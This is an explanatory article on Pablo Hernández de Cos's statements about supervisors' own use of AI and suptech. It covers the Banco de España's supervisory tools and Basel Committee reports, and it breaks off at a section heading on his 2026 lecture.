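# Pablo Hernández de Cos on supervisors' own use of AI and suptech

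## What suptech is, and his first statements on it in 2019

Pablo Hernández de Cos, a Spanish economist, was Governor of the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, from 2018 to 2024, chaired the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision from 2019 to 2024, and has been General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) since July 2025. All three institutions have worked on suptech (supervisory technology), which covers the big data, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new tools that financial supervisors use in their own work. His own remarks on suptech are few and short, and most of his speeches on AI concern banks or the economy. Anyone looking for his position therefore has to separate his remarks from what these institutions published before, during and after his time leading them.

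His background is in economics, not technology. According to his official BIS biography, he joined the Banco de España in 1997 and was its Director General for Economics, Statistics and Research before becoming governor.

His three offices carried different powers. As governor he headed a banking supervisor, a public authority that checks whether banks are sound and follow the rules. He could have its staff build or buy new tools, but he did not decide alone, because in the euro area the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities supervise banks together through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks.

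The Basel Committee sets global standards for bank regulation but has no legal power to enforce them. It had 45 members in March 2019, when its oversight body elected Pablo Hernández de Cos as chair (Banco de España, *Pablo Hernández de Cos, new Chair of the Basel Committee*, 2019). A chair can steer the agenda and speak for the Committee, but national authorities decide what to do with its advice. Hernández de Cos held the post until his successor's term began on 11 June 2024 (BIS, *Erik Thedéen appointed as Chair of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, 2024).

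The BIS, which is owned by central banks and hosts the Committee in Basel, appointed him for five years from 1 July 2025 (BIS, 2024). He manages its staff and their research, but he cannot instruct any central bank or supervisor. He may move to a more powerful post, the presidency of the ECB. According to Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos* (2026), euro area governments agreed on 26 November 2026 to recommend him, with formal appointment expected in December. Christine Lagarde, the current president, leaves on 7 February 2027.

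### Where software enters a supervisor's work

Banking supervision runs in a cycle. Banks send in returns, which are standard reports on their capital, loans and other positions. Analysts check the figures, compare each bank with its peers and its own past, and rate its risks. Inspectors then visit, read loan files, question managers and test controls. The supervisor uses these findings to decide whether a bank must hold more capital, change a practice or replace a manager, and enforces the decision if the bank does not comply. Some of this work is mechanical, but some requires supervisory judgement, a reasoned assessment of a bank where rules and data do not settle the matter.

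Supervisors can use software at every step. In collection, a bank's computers can send returns directly to the supervisor's, and programs can check the data on arrival. The most useful catalogue of tools for the later steps is in *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024), a study for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors put standards into practice. One authority uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, to find loans that small lenders have put in the wrong risk class. The tool can go through a lender's whole portfolio faster than people can check it by hand or by random sampling. Another authority scores banks on their defences against cyberattack, so that inspectors can concentrate on those with weak defences.

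Some tools help supervisors prepare for decisions. One uses language processing to screen the questionnaires that prospective board members fill in and highlights possible problems for a supervisor to consider. One authority intended another tool to draft working papers and letters to banks, steps it thought required no judgement. Supervisors have been slow to use it, which the authority attributes to a lack of confidence in the tool. Of the 32 authorities that answered Prenio's survey, 53% had at least one tool that had become indispensable to some part of their work.

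### Definitions and generations

The word "suptech" dates from 2017, according to Prenio, and its meaning has never been fully agreed. Broeders and Prenio (2018), in *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*, defined it as supervisory agencies' use of innovative technology to support supervision. Di Castri, Hohl and colleagues (2019), in *The suptech generations*, narrowed it to tools that apply big data or AI. Under both definitions, it differs from "regtech", the technology banks use to comply with rules and report to the authorities.

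The narrower definition addressed the practical question of whether a supervisor that replaces emailed spreadsheets with a web portal has adopted suptech or only improved its office technology. In BFA Global's *The Emergence of ‘SupTech’*, one of the paper's co-authors explained the answer, a scheme that sorts supervisors' technology into four generations and counts only the last two as suptech.

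| Generation | What it consists of | Suptech? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Manual data entry, spot checks for errors, static reports | No |
| Second | Web portals and automation of some paper-based processes | No |
| Third | Big data systems that hold more detailed, varied and frequent data and support predictive statistics | Yes |
| Fourth | AI, including machine learning, on top of a big data system | Yes |

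Each generation of suptech usually builds on the one before. Most AI models need large amounts of data, so an authority that keeps its figures in scattered spreadsheets has little to run such models on. Skipping a generation is possible but, according to BFA Global, few authorities had tried it.

In 2019 there was little advanced suptech. The co-authors surveyed 38 institutions and found that about a third of the reported projects were experimental and another third were under development. Around a tenth of the responses described ordinary computer upgrades. This changed slowly. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2023* (2023) found that 81% of surveyed authorities were involved in suptech initiatives, but most of what they had deployed was still first- or second-generation. By the stricter definition, then, much of what authorities call suptech does not qualify. The Banco de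 España's *Supervision Report 2020* used a definition between the stricter and looser ones, which covered big data, AI and "other innovative technologies".

### The Basel Committee's advice of 2018

Both of Hernández de Cos's 2019 statements draw on the Basel Committee's *Implications of fintech developments for banks and bank supervisors* (2018), which came out that February, a year before he became the Committee's chair and some months before he became governor. The Committee published it as "Sound Practices", a form of guidance, and its website still lists the document as current. Its main subject is fintech, meaning technology-driven innovation in financial services. A task force surveyed member authorities and drew ten implications, each with a matching "consideration" for banks or supervisors. Eight deal with risks in banks, with the rules, or with cooperation and contact with innovative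 firms. The other two, the seventh and eighth, are about how supervisors themselves work.

Implication 7 is that supervisors may have to reassess their own staffing and training, and perhaps add specialists, if banks change their business models. The surveys behind it found that some authorities had set up separate fintech units, most with about five full-time staff and one with 20. Many had started training programmes, but only a few were reviewing whether they employed the right people. The Committee suggested that supervisors might hire data scientists, mathematicians and statisticians as well as IT experts. Its reason was that supervisors needed to understand what banks were doing, but the tools in implication 8 also need staff who can build models for the supervisor's own use.

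Implication 8 concerns suptech. The technologies that help banks and fintech firms, including AI, machine learning and cloud computing, may also make supervision more efficient and effective, so supervisors could explore them and share their experience. The Committee called its members' involvement "nascent" and had few cases to report. One supervisor had used language-processing AI to mark potentially sensitive paragraphs in visit reports from pension funds. The Bank of England had tested AI tools to look for anomalies in supervisory data.

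The Committee also listed obstacles: procurement rules, limits on moving data across borders, and a lack of transparency about how a new technology, such as AI, works and who controls it. The last is an early version of the concern now called explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a model gave a particular output. The Committee proposed no remedy for this lack of transparency.

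The considerations on skills and suptech are not binding. They describe what supervisors "could" or "may wish" to do, and the Committee explained that it wanted to describe existing practice before deciding whether any requirements were needed.

### April 2019: worth exploring

Hernández de Cos first spoke about suptech on 30 April 2019, less than eight weeks into his chairmanship, before the central bank governors of CEMLA, the Center for Latin American Monetary Studies. *Participation in the roundtable “Regulating fintech”* (Hernández de Cos, 2019) is mostly about new competitors to banks, the large technology companies, and how to apply the same rules to the same risks. Towards the end, he recalled the Committee's 2018 document and picked out banks' own governance and risk management, and cooperation between authorities, as two central features. A little later he devoted two sentences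 to suptech, saying that the document also pointed to technologies supervisors could use themselves, and that these merited exploring because they would make supervision more efficient and effective.

Hernández de Cos credited the idea to the Committee and added nothing to it, though he may have expressed it with more confidence. The Committee had written that the technologies "may also have the potential" to improve supervision, while he said they "would" improve it. One verb in a short speech is weak evidence of enthusiasm, and he concluded only that supervisors should look into the matter.

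Elsewhere in the same talk he was more wary of algorithms, warning that the financial system might become more volatile if many firms used the same ones. He also warned that because the new technologies had not been through a full credit cycle, nobody yet knew how they would affect lending standards. He was speaking about the firms under supervision and did not extend either warning to supervisors, but both could apply to them too. Authorities that rely on similar models could overlook the same weakness at the same time, and a model trained in good years may be unreliable in bad ones.

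### November 2019: human judgment

Hernández de Cos made his second statement on 19 November 2019 at Euro Finance Week, a banking conference in Frankfurt. *Financial technology* (Hernández de Cos, 2019), his keynote there as Committee chair and governor, listed all ten implications by number. The seventh was the need to adapt the supervisory skill set, and the eighth was the potential opportunities for supervisors in suptech. Each got one line, without comment. He then announced further Committee work on three fintech topics. The one on AI and machine learning was about managing the risks of their use in financial services, and none was about supervisors' own use of AI.

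His most relevant remark came earlier in the speech, while he was questioning the hype around fintech. Whatever the advances in technology, he said, "the role of human judgment is an essential element in banking and supervision". He had just placed fintech in a 150-year history that began with the transatlantic telegraph cable, and had mentioned the suspicion that some innovation is theatre. Immediately afterwards he pointed out that fintech and big technology companies supplied just 0.5% of total credit at the end of 2017. He was using human judgment as one more reason to doubt that technology was about to overturn banking. He did not present it as a rule for suptech, and did not return to it when he discussed suptech later in the speech.

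Even so, his qualification about advances in technology commits him to the view that better models would not, by themselves, make people dispensable. He could not consistently support a system in which software collected the data, judged the bank and imposed the measure with no person involved. He left almost everything short of that open to interpretation. With the tool that looks for misclassified loans, one supervisor might say that human judgment enters when somebody decides what to do about the loans it has flagged. Another might object that classifying a loan is already a judgment, because it depends on an estimate of future losses. Both could cite the Frankfurt sentence. Risk scores that determine where inspectors go are a harder case, because if a bank gets a low score and nobody looks at it, no person may have judged that bank.

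He spoke of banking and supervision together, so his view of algorithms in banking is a small clue to what he meant for supervision. In April he had described the growing role of automated algorithms in granting loans and detecting fraud, and he had not objected to it. If human judgment can remain essential to banking while algorithms help decide on individual loans, he probably did not mean that a person must take every decision. This inference may not hold for supervision, because a bank that refuses a loan is making a commercial choice, whereas a supervisor that orders a bank to raise capital is exercising public authority and must be able to give reasons. He may well have wanted stricter limits for supervisors, but he did not set any out in 2019.

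A paper published by the BIS in June 2024 describes the human role more exactly. In it, Prenio wrote that supervisors should understand such tools as a help in identifying potential issues, not as something that dictates their decisions. However, the paper gives only Prenio's own views, and it appeared a year before Hernández de Cos took over at the BIS.

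## AI tools for supervision at the Banco de España, 2020–2024

Most of the Banco de España's suptech work under Hernández de Cos was part of a strategic plan that he had promised and then helped to lead. The central bank's staff developed the tools and wrote the descriptions of them.

### The Strategic Plan 2024

In October 2018 Hernández de Cos told the Spanish Congress that the central bank would draw up its first strategic plan. The Governing Council approved the plan on 9 January 2020 (Banco de España, 2020), and staff had until the end of 2024 to carry it out.

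Three of the five objectives in the Banco de España's *Strategic Plan 2024* (2020) bear on suptech. One is to spot risks to stability sooner by adopting new technologies and combining all the central bank's internal and external data, particularly for predictive analysis. Another is to modernise the bank by setting a timetable for digital transformation, strengthening cybersecurity, redesigning how it processes information and starting a data governance programme. A third is to gain influence abroad by trying to become a leading banking supervisor, especially of credit and technology risk.

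The plan mentions AI only in a list of technologies that could transform organisations, alongside cloud storage and blockchain. Hernández de Cos's signed foreword mentions a changing technological environment, but not AI or suptech. The plan made the governor and deputy governor its overall "driving force", so he shares responsibility for the decision to bring new technology into supervision, though that does not mean he chose any particular tool.

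### From a forum to a roadmap

Supervisors already had some tools when the plan began. In its supervision report for 2020, the Banco de España listed software that checked and sorted documents, detected errors in leveraged transactions (deals that rely heavily on debt) and inferred relationships between borrowers. The banking supervision department had also set up a forum of inspectors, modelling experts and IT specialists, and was designing a suptech strategy. It wanted its divisions to share knowledge, to identify the processes most worth digitalising, and to consider whether specialists should analyse the data.

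The department also joined the digitalisation agenda of the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), including a working group that looked for uses of suptech. The teams that supervise Spain's largest banks include staff from several authorities, so a tool that only the Banco de España used would have been of limited help to them.

The strategy led to a roadmap that ran to the end of 2024. Staff set it out in the Banco de España's *Suptech*, a blog post that appeared while Hernández de Cos was governor and carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. It has four courses of action:

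- **Cooperation with the SSM.** Spanish specialists help to create SSM tools and encourage colleagues to use them. The SSM also selected the Banco de España as a suptech centre, which means that it can share some of its own tools with other supervisors.
- **In-house tools.** Staff build these around the data that the central bank already holds.
- **A culture of innovation.** The forum lets experts exchange good practice, and supervisors work with the IT department on digital transformation and a new analysis hub.
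- **Training in data science.** The central bank's own staff teach the courses, some of which are open to other SSM supervisors and to members of the Association of Supervisors of Banks of the Americas.

### The Central Credit Register

The in-house tools rely mainly on the Central Credit Register, the Banco de España's loan-level database of credit granted by institutions. Supervisors also have large collections of confidential returns, which contain each bank's accounting totals, and of texts such as news articles, contracts and reports. The returns show how much a bank has lent, but not the details of individual loans. If a bank replaces cautious mortgages with risky ones while its total lending stays the same, the register may reveal a change that the total does not.

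The register also lets staff compare one lender's loans with another's and follow the same loan from month to month. It suits machine learning because it offers far more examples than bank-level totals would. In 2020, the Banco de España already counted the analysis of such detailed data, and of credit risk, among its comparative advantages.

But banks supply the data and make mistakes, so the first line of work in the roadmap was to improve the register. Each month, staff compare what a bank has sent to the register with the corresponding items in its confidential returns. Supervisors can then take up any mismatches with the bank. The check doesn't detect cases where a bank has made the same error in both.

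### What the tools do

The Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2023*, published in April 2024, describes three further tools. The first, Avalanch, uses machine learning to find changes in new mortgage lending through a technique called adversarial validation. Roughly, the program takes two sets of loans, such as one bank's new mortgages in March and in April, and uses each loan's features to predict which set it belongs to. The two sets are alike if the predictions are no better than chance, but if they are better, something has changed, and the features the program used show where to look.

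Avalanch uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits. In the published example, the tree first splits mortgages by whether their term is more than 30 years, then by whether the branch is in Spain or abroad, and then by the interest spread or the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. Staff can also compare two banks, or loans sold through agents with loans sold in branches. A difference may mean that a bank has loosened its lending policy, or it may be a reporting error, and the supervisor who receives the result has to find out which.

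Grafos draws network diagrams from loan data, which link borrowers to guarantors and collateral, and from data on which companies own which. Supervisors can search and filter the diagrams on an ordinary office computer. The program can also calculate a parent company's effective stake in a distant subsidiary. If a parent owns 60% of one company and that company owns half of another, the effective stake is 30%. The calculation is hard with hundreds of companies, especially when some own shares in each other in a loop. Such loops may mean that the group is using its capital inefficiently. Supervisors can also use the diagrams to see how a banking group has changed between two dates or what a merger would produce.

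The last tool, Transition Matrices, tracks late payment. Its input is the number of months by which each loan in the register is in arrears. For each pair of arrears levels it calculates a coefficient:

*share moving from x to y = lending that was x months late last month and is y months late now ÷ all lending that was x months late last month*

If borrowers were one month late on €100 million of loans in March and two months late on €30 million of those loans by April, the coefficient is 30%. An analyst can use a series of these monthly tables to estimate a portfolio's future losses, and a rise in the coefficients at many banks at once would point to a general downturn in payments. Someone still has to judge whether past behaviour is a reliable guide, especially if the coefficients come from good years.

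Avalanch is the only one of these tools that the Banco de España describes as machine learning. Reconciliation checks data, Grafos mainly draws and measures networks, and Transition Matrices uses statistics. All may be useful, but they are a modest form of AI. Most would qualify as suptech because of the amount of data they handle.

The same report is cautious about machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It calls for people to understand how such a model reaches its results, so that they can check its economic logic and override it where necessary. The report does not say whether the supervisor's own tools must meet this standard. Avalanch would probably meet it fairly well, since a person can read each split in a small decision tree.

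### Why an inspector must still check

The descriptions of these tools do not include error rates. The following arithmetic example shows why those rates matter, but it is invented and does not describe any tool at the Banco de España.

A supervisor runs a program over 100,000 loans, of which 1,000 (1%) are in the wrong risk class. The program catches 800 of these errors (80%) and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 correct loans. The inspector gets a list of 5,750 loans, of which only 14% are real errors.

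The list is still useful, because an inspector who checked 5,750 loans at random would expect to find only about 58 errors. But if the supervisor ordered the bank to reclassify every loan on the list, about six out of seven changes would be wrong.

Because errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms among the correct loans produces more flags than the errors do. A program that caught all 1,000 errors but still wrongly flagged 5% of the correct loans would raise the share of flagged loans with real errors only from 14% to 17%. If it caught 800 as before but wrongly flagged only 1%, the share would rise to 45%. For an inspector with limited time, reducing false alarms may therefore help more than catching more errors, although the program would still miss 200 errors.

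### Results and responsibility

Near the end of Hernández de Cos's term, the Banco de España reported in its *Outcome of the Strategic Plan 2020-2024* (2024) that it had automated 61 processes. It estimated that this had saved staff 390,129 hours of repetitive work between 2020 and the end of 2023. At about 1,650 working hours a year, that equals roughly 60 full-time employees in each of the four years. The figure covers the whole institution, and much of the saving may have come from ordinary automation. On suptech, the bank said only that better use of data had helped promote advanced technology in supervision. It gave no figures for problems that supervisors had found earlier or losses they had prevented.

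An outside review offers better evidence. It began in 2023 and examined governance, staff development and coordination with the SSM, among other things, according to the Banco de España's *Evaluation of the suptech function*. In the Banco de España's summary, the independent experts praised senior management's support, the explicit strategy and the formal process for developing tools, and considered some of this more advanced than at other authorities. They also recommended deploying the tools more effectively, making them part of the supervisory process, providing more resources and developing a "digital mindset" among supervisors. The institution seems to have been better at planning and building tools than at getting supervisors to use them.

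These documents' praise for senior management comes closest to crediting Hernández de Cos with a part in suptech, but it does not name him. His signed foreword to the 2023 supervision report, *Presentation by the Governor* (April 2024), covers interest rates, the banking turmoil of March 2023 and the Basel III capital rules, but does not mention AI or suptech.

Hernández de Cos's deputy, Margarita Delgado, called for "clear support for SupTech tools" to make the SSM more efficient in the Banco de España's *Interview with the Deputy Governor Margarita Delgado Tejero*, part of the same report. She also argued that supervisors had to use innovative technology themselves and understand the machine learning that banks use. Hernández de Cos did not express this support in his four-page foreword, but that is not a sign that he disagreed with her.

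In an unsigned box in the report, the Banco de España argued that suptech should make procedures more efficient and so leave more room for work that depends on expert judgement. This is close to Hernández de Cos's 2019 remark in Frankfurt about human judgement, but it is the institution's text.

### Generative AI and the work after he left

Generative AI came late in his term. In their blog post, Banco de España staff described generative tools to help people create content as work in progress. They were also working on language analysis to get more information out of texts.

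Delgado, by then a former deputy governor, later described a more ambitious use of AI in *Supervisors use generative AI to tame ‘chaotic’ data*, an article on the news site Risk.net. She said supervisors were using AI "to put some order amidst the chaos". The article describes regulators using generative AI to link credit data with unstructured sources such as news reports, and includes a warning from experts against relying too heavily on the technology.

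A credit register can show that a company has stopped paying, but not why. A news report that the company's main customer has collapsed might explain the missed payments, or warn the supervisor before they happen. But the software has to match the company in the news to the right borrower in the register. If it mixes up two similar names or produces a false connection, a supervisor may waste time on a healthy company or overlook one in trouble.

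*Artificial intelligence in the financial system* appeared in autumn 2024, after Hernández de Cos had left the Banco de España. Balsategui, Gorjón and Marqués (2024) work at the bank but wrote it in their own names. They explained that a language model always returns some text unless instructed otherwise, so it can produce a plausible answer with no basis in its data. To reduce such errors, they suggested that users write more precise instructions, or that developers either have the model search a private set of documents for its answer or adjust the model itself, which is the most expensive option. Searching documents is attractive for supervisors because they can check the answer against the source. They also found that most uses of generative AI were still tests or pilots, in which the models assisted people and usually ran in isolated environments to protect sensitive data.

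According to the Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024*, also published after his departure, staff under his successors followed up the outside review with an action plan and a new roadmap for 2025 and 2026, with more emphasis on making tools accessible and part of everyday supervision. Grafos had become the basis for a successful application in Navi, the SSM's network tool, which can now draw the structure of banking groups from their regulatory returns.

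Staff were also exploring two new tools. One takes in company news, identifies the companies, maps the links between them and analyses market sentiment, to warn supervisors early about firms in difficulty. The other combines the central bank's data with the land registry and environmental maps. Supervisors could use it to see which loans have collateral in areas at risk of flooding, without asking banks for more data.

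In a separate box on AI, the Banco de España announced a working group drawn from across the institution. Its tasks included finding uses for AI and developing internal rules for using it ethically and responsibly. The central bank also expected to become the authority under the European Union's AI Act that checks banks' use of AI in lending to individuals.

By the time of the Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2025*, staff had extended the news tool to operational risks and proposed more than 140 uses for AI across the institution. A committee of members of the governing bodies and outside experts heard the case for 15 of them, and the central bank chose two strategic projects in banking supervision. Staff had also built a generative AI prototype for work on audit reports and used it to compare commercial and open-source models.

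## Skills, caution and cooperation: his Basel Committee speeches, 2022–2024

While staff at the Banco de España were building tools, Hernández de Cos was speaking for the Basel Committee, which he chaired, mostly about the AI that banks use. In its work programme for 2021–22, the Committee had promised to focus on the role of AI and machine learning "in banking and supervision", but its *Newsletter on artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published in March 2022, dealt with banks.

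The newsletter summarised internal discussions and set no new expectations. In it, the Committee named three subjects for further work: how far people can understand and explain a model's results, who is responsible for AI-driven decisions, and what wide use of AI would mean for banks' resilience and for financial stability. The newsletter mentions supervisors overseeing banks and exchanging views with one another, but it does not discuss models they might run themselves.

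### September 2022: GPT-3 in Prague

On 9 September 2022, Hernández de Cos gave a speech titled *Trust, digitalisation and banking* at a conference in Prague run by Eurofi, a European forum on financial policy. He read out a list of the risks that digitalisation poses to banks, then revealed that GPT-3, an early large language model, had written it. He thought the passage illustrated the promise of AI, and was not surprised that banks and supervisors were increasingly interested in using it to work more efficiently and manage risk better. He did not say which supervisory tasks it might help with.

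He also described how GPT-3, when asked about Eurofi, had produced a fluent paragraph recommending it as a reliable and affordable car. His audience could spot the mistake at once, but a supervisor might miss a similar one in an AI-generated summary of an unfamiliar bank's files.

His other doubts concerned AI models in general. He said that understanding a model's outputs, including their biases and limits, was key to decision-making, risk management and supervisory oversight. AI makes this harder because the variables interact in complex ways. He also expected models to perform poorly in unprecedented events. In a footnote he cited the 2019 Christchurch terrorist attack, which the attacker streamed live on Facebook. Facebook said its detection systems missed the video because they needed large volumes of similar footage for training, and such attacks are rare. He did not draw the comparison,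 but large bank failures are rare too, so a supervisor's early-warning model could have the same weakness.

He concluded that advances in financial technology "will not replace the critical role of human judgment in banking and supervision". This is close to his 2019 statement, but he supported it better. In 2019 he was arguing against hype, whereas in Prague he had just explained how models fail. If those failures are the reason for keeping people involved, human judgement matters most when a situation is new or nobody can explain the model's answer.

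### November 2022: the competition for experts

His fullest remarks on supervisors' skills came on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hernández de Cos's *International cooperation in a world of digitalisation* (2022) was the keynote at an online conference of more than 450 people, most of them banking supervisors, from about 90 jurisdictions. He had been describing how banks must invest in technology under great uncertainty, and said that supervisors faced similar challenges. The argument takes one paragraph:

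1. Supervisors must be able to assess new technologies and the complex processes behind banks' products, so they need more knowledge and capability.
2. In some cases they compete for the same small set of experts with banks, which in turn compete with technology companies.
3. Under such constraints, erring on the side of caution "may be necessary as a first approximation", to ensure that banks use innovation responsibly.
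4. This is nevertheless "a long-distance race", and supervisors will have to adapt their methods to a digital world.

The caution in the third step concerns what supervisors allow banks to do, not how quickly supervisors adopt AI themselves. His one direct comment on supervisors' tools comes earlier in the speech, where he said that better analytics and big data can help improve supervisory oversight as well as risk management.

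He did not connect that comment with the shortage of experts, but suptech can make the shortage worse before easing it. Suppose an authority has ten specialists who each review four bank models a year, for a total of 40. It moves two of them to building a tool, and reviews fall to 32. The next year, the tool lets each of the other eight complete six reviews, and the total rises to 48. The authority has then made up its lost reviews by the end of the second year, provided that the two builders stay to maintain the tool. If a bank hires them away, the authority may be left with eight reviewers and software that nobody can repair.

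### Does caution buy time?

His argument that scarce expertise calls for caution depends on an unstated assumption that wrongly allowing a harmful model does more harm than delaying a useful one. This is plausible for a model that approves mortgages, because the losses may appear only years later, when the loans are already on the bank's books, but much less so for a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens. Caution also has to be temporary, as "first approximation" suggests, and supervisors have to use the time to learn, but he did not say how they would know when to relax.

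For a while, supervisors did have time. The Basel Committee's *Digitalisation of finance* (May 2024) found that banks still made limited use of generative AI, especially with customers and in riskier activities. Some banks said they were cautious with AI partly because they were unsure what regulators expected, which suggests that regulators could slow banks down without meaning to.

Supervisors seem to have made limited use of the time. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings and data company S&P Global, cited surveys in which 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI, while 2% of supervisors had sustained deployment. Of 148 supervisors in a December 2025 study, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they could not adequately assess AI tools. He had called for these capabilities three years earlier. Some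 of the article's authors come from Digital Transformation Solutions, which runs a technology platform for governments and may benefit if supervisors buy more technology, but the supervisors reported the shortfall themselves.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) also compares firms with their regulators. According to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*, 40% of the 130 regulators surveyed were still exploring AI, while 40% of financial firms were already scaling it up or using it to transform their operations. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that only 24% of authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. This lack of data is more worrying than the gap in adoption, because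 an authority that restrains banks without finding out what they are doing is not using the delay to learn.

Supervisors can apparently adopt AI quickly. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, the share of authorities using AI for supervision rose from 24.2% in the 2025 survey to about three-quarters a year later. Only 35 institutions supplied data, and Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* shows that the most common uses were summarising and preparing documents. These results are compatible with the Cambridge figures, because an authority can use AI for summaries and still be at an early stage. Staff who use a language model every day will learn something about its errors, but not how to challenge a bank's credit model.

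None of these surveys can show that caution caused the gap. Fernández and colleagues blame poor data, missing skills, old computer systems and rigid procurement rules, as well as supervisors' insistence on tools they can explain and defend legally. Only the last is a form of caution, and it applies to supervisors' own tools. An authority could limit risky models at banks while testing AI in its own work. That combination fits the November argument best, since the authority would gain time from the limits and experience from the trials. If it limited banks' models without running its own trials, the gap would probably widen.

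According to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*, the Cambridge researchers want regulators to adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to match the systems that firms use. Hernández de Cos proposed nothing similar in the November speech.

### His tests for banks' models, applied to supervisors

In the same speech he set out what banks should attend to when they use AI. Much of the wording came from the March newsletter, but he was firmer about explainability and governance. The Committee had observed that banks were generally trying to keep their models transparent, in proportion to the risk of the activity. He said that explainability and governance "should continue to be a key responsibility of the banks".

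He did not apply these tests to supervisors. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from what he asked of banks.

| Test | What he said about banks | What it would require of a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Banks are responsible for explaining and governing their models | Staff can tell a bank which facts led a tool to flag it |
| Data | Large, complex data sets make quality, relevance, security and confidentiality harder to ensure | Staff check banks' data before using them, and keep one bank's secrets from other banks and from software vendors |
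| Bias | Models can reflect biases and errors in their data, with unethical results if banks manage them badly | Staff test whether a tool singles out some banks for reasons unrelated to risk |
| Bought-in models | A bank remains accountable for due diligence and oversight when someone else builds the model | The authority answers for the tool's errors, whoever built it |

Bias may be the hardest test for a supervisor to pass, because a tool learns from records that reflect where inspectors chose to look. In a hypothetical group of 100 large banks and 100 small ones, ten of each have weak controls. Inspectors visit 80 of the large banks and 20 of the small ones, picked at random within each group, and find every weakness at the banks they visit. On average, they will record eight weak large banks and two weak small ones. If a developer trains a model on these records and treats every unvisited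 bank as sound, the model will rate large banks as four times as risky, although the true rates are equal. Inspectors who follow the model's ratings will go back to the large banks, and their new findings will seem to confirm those ratings. One remedy is to keep choosing some inspections at random.

Staff at the Banco de España supported the general idea after Hernández de Cos had left. Balsategui and colleagues wrote that authorities and central banks face the same dilemmas as the private sector when they apply AI, and that understanding and containing the risks is paramount for them.

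A supervisor checks a bank's model from outside, but often nobody does the same for the supervisor's own model. An authority might therefore need a separate team, or another authority, to validate its tools. But the newsletter's principle of matching transparency to risk would allow lighter checks on a program that sorts documents than on one that helps set a bank's capital requirement.

### April 2024: an untested technology

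On 17 April 2024 Hernández de Cos addressed the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, in Washington. In the speech, *Managing AI in banking* (2024), he declined to say definitively whether AI in banking was a net positive or negative for financial stability. His main message was that AI had not yet gone through a full financial cycle, the long rise and fall of credit and asset prices, and that unchecked models could amplify future banking crises. He thought these problems could be overcome, provided that central banks and supervisors "adjust to this new reality and collaborate effectively".

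The two conditions build on his November 2022 speech, in which he asked supervisors to "adjust" and to cooperate. "Adjust" could include using AI in supervision, but it could equally mean new rules for banks or better training for inspectors, and he does not specify which in his main message.

He was more specific about cooperation. Jones (2024), in *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning*, reported for Reuters that he wanted central banks and regulators to work together on a common regulatory baseline for overseeing AI. In 2022 he had justified cooperation on the grounds that financial stability is a global public good. When a bank fails, some of the damage falls on other countries, so each country has too little incentive to pay for prevention. This is an argument for common standards. He did not argue in either speech for sharing software and experts, which would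 also help authorities that cannot hire enough specialists.

### May 2024: the Committee on capacity, data and suptech

*Digitalisation of finance* came out on 16 May 2024, less than four weeks before his successor took over as chair. The Basel Committee (2024) said the report sets out eight implications for banks and supervisors and builds on the Sound Practices of 2018. Like the newsletter, it is not formal guidance. It is also a collective text, so it shows what the Committee's members could agree on while he was chair and may differ from his own views.

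The Basel Committee confirmed the capacity problem he had raised in 2022. A lack of specialist knowledge was one of the common challenges supervisors reported, and the speed of innovation made it worse. Authorities had responded by running internal courses, setting up specialist risk teams and recruiting people with expertise in new technology. One had opened a digital finance academy, and some relied on internal networks of experts. The Committee recommended that banks and supervisors have the skills to understand and implement new technologies, so its advice on staffing extends to supervisors' own tools. It did not say how public authorities could outbid banks for skilled staff.

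Suptech had spread since 2018, when the Committee had few cases to report. Many supervisors now used it, for example to summarise texts, find unusual cases during money-laundering inspections, and challenge banks' assessments of credit risk. Some used it to monitor cryptoasset projects. Others used AI chat services to answer banks' questions about the rules, although a wrong answer could lead a bank to break those rules.

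The Committee called data a critical resource for banks and supervisors, and wanted both to protect it accordingly. It named specific measures for banks, such as strong data governance and secure methods of sharing. For supervisors, it suggested only that they assess banks' practices and spread the better ones. It did not say how supervisors should protect the confidential data they collect.

Its most concrete advice on generative AI also comes from banks. Some banks allowed the technology only for low-risk work in which it made no decisions. Others ran it on their own machines to avoid sharing data, trained staff to recognise its errors, or accepted only models that could trace a text back to its sources. A supervisor could adopt all of these measures, although the Committee did not suggest doing so.

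The Committee was clearer than Hernández de Cos had been about how suptech should relate to supervisors' judgement. He had discussed human judgement in supervision and the benefits of new tools separately. The Committee said that suptech can make supervisors more efficient and support their work, but "should augment rather than replace the role of supervisory judgment". Under this standard, a program could list loans for an inspector to read but should not change a bank's rating automatically. It is less clear whether a supervisor who approves every rating the program proposes meets the standard, because the supervisor formally decides but may add nothing. An authority could investigate by recording how often its staff overrule the tool and whether they turn out to be right.

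The Committee added that technology should not reduce supervisors' "ability and willingness to take actions" against unsafe practices. Inspectors could lose skills they no longer practise because a tool does the work, and a reassuring score could make them less willing to act promptly.

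## AI inside central banks during his time at the BIS, 2025–2026

As General Manager of the BIS, Hernández de Cos has said much more about supervisors' judgement than about their software. In 2026 he gave a lecture in Geneva on simplifying bank rules, a speech in Basel on how supervisors work, and a speech in Mumbai on AI and the economy. Of the three, only the Geneva lecture mentions that supervisors might use AI themselves, in half a sentence. The detail on how an authority should run its own AI is in BIS publications by other people, the fullest of which came out before he arrived.

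### March 2026: simpler rules, better-equipped supervisors

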